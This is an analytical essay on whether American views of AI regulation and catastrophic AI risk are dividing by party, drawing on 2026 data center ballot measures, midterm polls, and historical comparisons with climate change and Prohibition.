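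Votes against data centers may reflect fear of AI. At a Newsweek event that Mills (2026) described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who co-directs the university's AI initiative, said he thinks wider anxieties about the technology influence how people see data centers. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at the same event that people in focus groups had called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether technology companies would use them for surveillance. When he explained that data centers power services like GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

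Distrust of AI probably makes a data center harder to accept, but Annenberg's figures suggest that it did not cause the 2026 surge in opposition. Over four months, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points while people's expectations of AI and their desire for regulation stayed flat. Heavy users of AI, who were more hopeful about it, opposed the data centers almost as often as people who never used it. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life, which are good reasons to object to a data center but are unrelated to superintelligence.

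### The ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centers and other developments.

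Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, together more than two-thirds of the total, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Several Ohio towns banned any data center that uses more than 25 megawatts. Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned data centers entirely. Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana are in counties that Trump won easily in 2024.

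Persily said that in the places that passed restrictions, "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans" in how they voted. These votes are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because they affected local jobs and taxes. But 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition to data centers. Residents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already angry and organized, and towns that would have welcomed a data center had no reason to hold a vote. The count also includes a measure in Emporia, Kansas, that banned certain battery storage systems rather than data centers.

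The measures show that Republican voters will restrict the AI industry where it affects them, regardless of what the president tells them. Towns can't pass laws on testing AI models, so the measures don't show how the same voters would respond to such a law.

### How much AI mattered to the result

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and much of the coverage partly credited data centers. Polls seem to conflict on how much the issue mattered. When Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent," according to Buchanan. Shortly before the election, NBC News found that 3 percent considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. Yet in exit polls cited in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026), 56 percent called them a "major" factor in their vote for Congress.

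The difference comes mostly from the question format. Cygnal and NBC made people pick one issue, and few would choose data centers over the cost of living. The exit pollsters let people call any number of issues major, and it is easy to say yes to a subject that has been heavily advertised for two months. So 56 percent is too high an estimate of how many votes data centers moved. One percent is probably too low, because some people who picked the cost of living were thinking of their electricity bills, which Democrats had spent the autumn blaming on data centers. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centers came up alongside health insurers and drug companies.

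Democrats also had many other advantages. NBC's exit polls found that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on it and on nearly everything else (Knox 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Trump was so unpopular that Democrats might have won Congress even if data centers had not been a campaign issue.

Newsweek tried to connect the losses to members' records, reporting the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard, as were two of the five defeated Republican senators. The Senate count is unreliable because one of the two boosters Newsweek named, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, appears to have been a House member running for an open seat.

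The House figure lacks a comparison group. Republicans in Congress are boosters on average, at least on data centers, so most of those who lost would be boosters even if voters had paid no attention to AI. If, for example, 80 percent of House Republicans in competitive seats had booster scores, we would expect about 12 of 15 losers to be boosters by chance alone, and Newsweek found 13. Testing whether the scores mattered would require comparing how often boosters and other Republicans lost in similar districts against similar opponents.

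Evidence on the other side has the same weakness. According to figures posted on X and cited by Reason, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggested that so many Republicans had turned against data centers that Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the subject most in difficult races, where they would have done worse anyway.

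Individual races are no easier to interpret. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71 percent in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers. Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him, despite Husted's bill on data centers' power costs. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline" and defeated Darline Graham. Abbott lost too, to Gina Hinojosa, who had dismissed his pause as an election ploy. Either voters didn't believe Republicans who changed their position late, or they were voting on other issues.

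### A Democratic issue that Republican voters share

The campaign did change which party people associated with the complaint about data centers. In August, neither party had an advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground districts, according to surveys by Hart Research for Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group. By Election Day, Democrats led by 21 points on the issue, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The same voters agreed by 56 percent to 20 that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people.

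Climate Power wants Democrats to take up the issue, and the second of those questions was close to a campaign slogan. Voters also preferred Democrats on almost everything that November, so part of the 21 points may be ordinary dislike of Republicans. But Rasmussen Reports, whose polls are popular with conservatives and tend to favor Republicans, had already found a significant Democratic advantage on AI in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September. Nearly two-thirds of voters in that poll favored regulating AI.

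Advertising is one likely cause. Candidates and groups spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states, according to Climate Power's figures from the tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats paid for $234 million of that and Republicans for $71 million. Democrats also talked about the subject most where Republicans were in charge. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all data center hot spots, Democrats whose platforms included hard-line positions on data centers won governorships that Republicans had held for years, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

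The parties' policies differed less than their advertisements did. Abbott paused construction across Texas. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, won re-election after taking the milder step of setting standards that data centers must meet to get permits. A week after the vote, Hawley asked for a national halt. A voter who knew only these three positions might have thought the Republicans were stricter.

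CBS News found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted Democratic. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they mostly voted Republican. They kept their view of data centers but gave it little weight in their vote, much as Lenz would expect of partisans. This is not yet sorting in Fiorina's sense, because most people in both parties held the same view.

Opinion on AI could also become sorted by party if voters leave their party over it, even if few are persuaded to change their views. A Republican who comes to care more about data centers than about immigration or taxes can stay in the party and be overruled, or leave. If many left, as Killian and Wilcox found on abortion, the gap between the parties would widen in polls even though hardly anyone had changed their opinion of AI. The Republicans who remained would be those least concerned about it.

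## How much a dissenting minority counts against the prediction

People who cite Republican critics of AI against the forecast usually reason like this:

1. The forecasters predicted that Republicans would favor deregulation and mock "doomers".
2. Hawley, Bannon, DeSantis and other well-known Republicans do neither.
3. Therefore the prediction failed.

The conclusion follows only if the forecasters meant that all members of each party would agree, because a prediction about party averages allows for dissenters. We can test the argument by applying it to an older issue whose outcome we know.

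### Climate change in 2003

If someone had predicted in 2003 that climate change would divide the parties, a skeptic could have pointed to John McCain, the Republican senator from Arizona. McCain and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, had written a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Companies that exceeded their limit would have paid three times the market price for each extra ton, according to Boston University's *McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill Rejected by Senate*.

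The skeptic could also have cited Republican presidents. Richard Nixon proposed the Environmental Protection Agency and signed the Endangered Species Act, and George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992.

The Senate rejected the McCain–Lieberman plan by 55 votes to 43 on 30 October 2003. Republicans opposed it by 45 to 6 and Democrats supported it by 36 to 10, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). McCain admitted losing an important fight but predicted that "we'll win over time because climate change is real", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003). Lieberman thought congressional attitudes were steadily improving. The 43 votes looked like progress because six years earlier the Senate had voted 95–0 against a treaty like the Kyoto Protocol.

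Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman tried again in 2005 to cap greenhouse gas emissions and lost by 60 to 38. In 2008 McCain became the Republican nominee for president while still promising to cap emissions. No Republican critic of AI has yet been nearly as prominent in the party.

The parties moved apart on the environment anyway. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored members of Congress on their votes since the early 1970s, with 100 the greenest score. In 1980, House Democrats averaged 54 and House Republicans 37 (EHN, 2021). In 2017, Democratic senators averaged 93 and Republican senators 1 (Eos, *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*). In 2023, 129 House Republicans scored zero (Cama, 2024, *Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard*). The league chooses which votes to count, scores votes on all environmental issues,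 not only climate, and almost always supports Democrats, so its scores may exaggerate the gap on climate.

Republican and Democratic voters also divided over climate change. They had differed little before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but in Gallup polls cited by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, the gap between the parties in worrying "a great deal" about the issue grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

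So in 2003 the argument from dissenters would have given the wrong answer. Congress looked about as divided by party then as it does now over AI. If you had guessed that every Republican senator would vote against the McCain–Lieberman plan and every Democrat for it, you would have been right about 81 of 97, or 84 percent. The same method gives 81 percent for the members whom NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* classified as critical or positive. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a recorded vote, while the second comes from a journalist's labels and leaves out members with mixed views.

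A party can lose its dissenters faster than it persuades them. Most of the six Republicans who supported McCain's plan left the Senate without changing their minds. Lincoln Chafee lost his seat in 2006 and Richard Lugar lost a primary in 2012. Judd Gregg and Olympia Snowe retired, and McCain died in office. By 2019 only Susan Collins was still in the Senate. Some Republicans who disagreed with their party on AI have also left Congress or are leaving. Romney left in January 2025, Greene resigned a year later, and Tillis is retiring.

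### Why climate change sorted

In the first years of the league's scores, most members had mixed records. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, traced how that changed. Geography can't be the main reason, even though the rural South became Republican and cities became more Democratic. In states with one senator from each party, both senators represented the same voters, but Karol found that the gap between their scores grew about as much as the gap between the parties in the whole Senate.

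The groups inside each party probably mattered more. In 1971–72, workers in energy and mining made up a slightly larger share of the population in Democrats' states and districts than in Republicans'. By 2015–16, their share was three times as large in Republicans' constituencies as in Democrats'. An article from the LSE (2024) similarly argues that environmental groups became more closely tied to Democrats and polluting industries to Republicans.

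Something like this could be happening with AI. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that technology companies had attached themselves so visibly to the Trump administration that they made "very easy enemies" for Democrats. He also described AI as a possible threat to organized labor, one of the Democrats' main supporters. Part of the dispute over climate is also becoming a dispute over AI. Alan Armstrong, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, complained that some Democrats were persuading themselves that climate change mattered more than winning the AI race.

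AI also differs from climate change in ways that should slow sorting. Democrats in Congress were greener than Republicans from the first scores onward, whereas in 2023 Republican voters were at least as worried about AI as Democrats. Coal and oil jobs are concentrated in certain states, so politicians there have a reason to protect them, but people almost everywhere could lose office work to AI. Karol also expected Republicans to side with their allies in industry only as long as doing so did them little political harm. If Republicans decide that AI hurt them in the 2026 midterms, that condition may no longer hold.

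### Issues that stayed bipartisan

Prohibition is Karol's example of an issue that never sorted. On average, Republicans supported the ban on alcohol more than Democrats did, but each party had many supporters and many opponents of it until repeal ended the issue in 1933.

Children's online safety is a current example. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a package that included Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act. The three opponents were the Democrat Ron Wyden and the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee, according to Deseret News (2024). *What They Are Saying* (2024), from Blackburn's office, reported that the act had 72 cosponsors by then.

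In June 2026 the House passed its own package instead of that version, by 267 votes to 117, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House package does not give platforms a duty of care (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). The impasse is therefore mainly between the House and the Senate (*Kids' safety package wins House approval*, posted by Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

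The senators credit years of hearings and meetings with families whose children had eating disorders or died by suicide, according to the Bend Bulletin's *In rare bipartisan vote, U.S. Senate passes package aimed at protecting kids*. That is plausible, since a grieving parent is hard to dismiss as a partisan. Both parties also already had reasons to act, because conservatives want to protect the family and liberals want to protect consumers. The companies on the other side were not firmly allied with either party, and presidents didn't send opposing cues. Trump's White House offered to support the act if Congress blocked state AI laws.

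Rules on children's use of chatbots have most of these advantages, which may be why Hawley's GUARD Act passed its committee 22–0. Rules on catastrophic AI risk have few of them. The president has called the danger a hoax, and no bereaved families can testify because the disaster hasn't happened. Children's safety could therefore stay bipartisan while the parties divide over catastrophic risk.

Blackburn and Blumenthal first introduced their act in February 2022. Despite its lasting bipartisan support, Congress had not enacted it by December 2026.

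Both parties also still support competing with China on AI, but they agree mostly on the goal. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found that politicians used the race to justify a wide variety of plans, and that Republicans often used it to argue for less regulation. The parties could similarly agree that losing control of AI would be terrible and still vote against each other's bills to prevent it.

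### A worked example with invented numbers

Climate change, which sorted by party, and Prohibition, which did not, both had prominent dissenters, so finding them on AI is weak evidence about whether it will sort. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, makes this more precise. You multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

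The probabilities in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, you give a 20 percent chance that Republicans are uniformly deregulatory, 50 percent that the parties differ on average, and 30 percent that they don't differ. You then see several prominent Republican dissenters. The chance of seeing them would be, say, 2 percent if Republicans were uniformly deregulatory, 60 percent if the parties differed on average, and 90 percent if they didn't differ.

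Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 for the uniform hypothesis, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for an average difference, and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for no difference. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.574, gives the new probabilities.

| | Republicans are uniform | Parties differ on average | Parties don't differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 20% | 50% | 30% |
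| After seeing several dissenters | about 1% | 52% | 47% |
| After also seeing a count like NOTUS's | under 1% | 88% | 11% |
| After seeing a count like Newsweek's instead | under 1% | 27% | 73% |

The dissenters almost rule out a uniform split between the parties, but they hardly help to decide whether the parties differ on average or not at all. An average difference was somewhat more likely than no difference before considering the dissenters, and it still is. Ten more dissenters wouldn't change this much, because most parties with an average position have at least ten members who reject it.

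A count of Congress is much more informative. Suppose a result like NOTUS's, with most Republicans positive about AI and most Democrats critical, would have a 30 percent chance if Republicans were uniform, 70 percent if the parties differed on average, and 10 percent if they didn't. Seeing that result would raise the probability of an average difference to about 88 percent. A result like Newsweek's, with the parties close on four issues out of five, might have chances of 5, 20 and 60 percent in the same three cases. Seeing that instead would leave you about 73 percent confident that the parties don't differ on average.

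Two people who start with the same beliefs and agree about every dissenter can reach opposite conclusions if they use different counts. Using both counts gives a probability of about 72 percent for an average difference, but only if the counts are separate evidence. They are not fully separate, because both rely on members' bills and public statements.

Neither count separates out concern about catastrophic risk, which is the forecasters' main concern. On that question, the likelihoods for each count should be closer together than in this example, so neither count should change anyone's estimate as much. The example also leaves out the party-line prediction.

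### Whether sorting has only been delayed

Voters in both parties still agree on AI in general terms. In a 2025 opinion piece for Deseret News, advocates of AI safeguards reported that 89 percent of Trump voters and 95 percent of Harris voters in their own poll wanted Congress to put safeguards before innovation. A Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in December 2026 found that 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But voters also differed little on climate change before 1997, so a defender of the prediction can say that the parties haven't finished dividing on AI.

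Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party had become a better predictor of people's concern about the environment, especially about global warming. But people seemed to sort by party only as they learned about the subject and about party leaders' views. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) says climate change began as a "hard" issue, one that seemed to require technical knowledge, but has since become "easy" for many people, who now react to it out of habit and loyalty.

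How an AI system might escape human control is still a hard issue in this sense, so we should expect broad agreement among voters after three years whether or not they later divide. If the chance of such agreement were, say, 70 percent if sorting was coming and 90 percent if it was not, observing it would only slightly lower our estimate that sorting will happen.

Members of Congress have divided by party faster than the public. Seth Magaziner recalled that the two parties were discussing AI together when he arrived in 2023. By June 2026, NOTUS found that members' views mostly followed party lines. On the standard account of sorting, politicians divide first, so this supports the delay argument better than anything in the polls.

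Republican dissenters may also do less to prevent sorting than Levendusky's theory suggests, because voters can react against the other party's leaders as well as follow their own. *Party Cues in the News* combined nearly 200 polls with an analysis of media coverage and found that cues from Democratic leaders were associated with growing climate skepticism among Republicans. A similar reaction on AI would be close to the "negative polarization" that Rosenblatt feared, and it could happen even if Republican leaders disagreed with one another.

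Republican concern about AI could weaken in 2027. In Courtney Rozen's reporting on the warnings of September 2026, Democrats were leading the calls for new rules and fewer Republicans were joining them. Bernie Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has called for a pause. Democrats will run both chambers of Congress from January. If Republican voters hear about catastrophic risk mainly from people they already distrust, some who now worry about it may begin to doubt it.

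Still, the delay argument needs a deadline, and the 2028 election would be a reasonable one. AI is getting far more attention now than climate change did in the 1990s, so voters should learn their leaders' positions sooner. Amram plans to update the grades for members of Congress every week, which should show whether a gap on existential risk is growing. If it isn't growing by the election, and Republicans who follow politics closely are still about as worried as those who don't, the prediction will be much harder to defend.

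### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Even if the parties never divide over AI, the forecasters could still have been right about what would have happened if nobody had acted. Programmers spent years before 2000 fixing software that could not handle the new date, and the lack of major failures that New Year didn't prove that their work was unnecessary.

Advocates' success in preventing partisan sorting can excuse a failed prediction only if the prediction was a conditional warning. A spring 2023 LessWrong post gave such a warning when it urged advocates to act before beliefs hardened, so its argument would still hold if they acted and succeeded. Another writer predicted unconditionally, after the 2024 elections, that the bipartisan consensus would collapse. If the consensus lasts for any reason, including advocates' efforts, that prediction was wrong.

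People acted on the warnings. AE Studio pitched AI risk to Republican lawmakers, and the Center for AI Safety lent money to Humans First. Some members of Congress are now trying to keep the issue bipartisan too. Slotkin wants a bipartisan House-Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the joint committee Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is founding the House AI safety caucus with Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer. He told Newsweek that Washington too often treats the choice as either doing nothing or banning AI.

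The politics of climate change give reason for caution about such efforts. In 2018 Karol thought party loyalty might be weakening because more Republicans were joining the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan group in the House. That November, Carlos Curbelo, the Florida Republican who had co-founded the caucus, lost his seat. Five years later, most House Republicans received a score of zero from the League of Conservation Voters.

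The campaigners also didn't cause much of the Republican concern about AI. Hawley proposed licensing developers in 2023, and the Southern Baptists passed their resolution that June, both before AE Studio began approaching Republicans. Governors opposed the state-law moratorium largely to protect their own powers. A fair test of the campaigners' influence would compare Republican offices they briefed with similar offices they didn't, but nobody seems to have published one.

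Predicting partisan division can also help cause it. If safety advocates believe Republicans will never listen, they have little reason to approach them, and Republicans then hear about the danger mostly from Democrats. In 2023 a LessWrong user advised against an interview with Glenn Beck, arguing that AI safety belonged with the left. Two years later, Beck signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.
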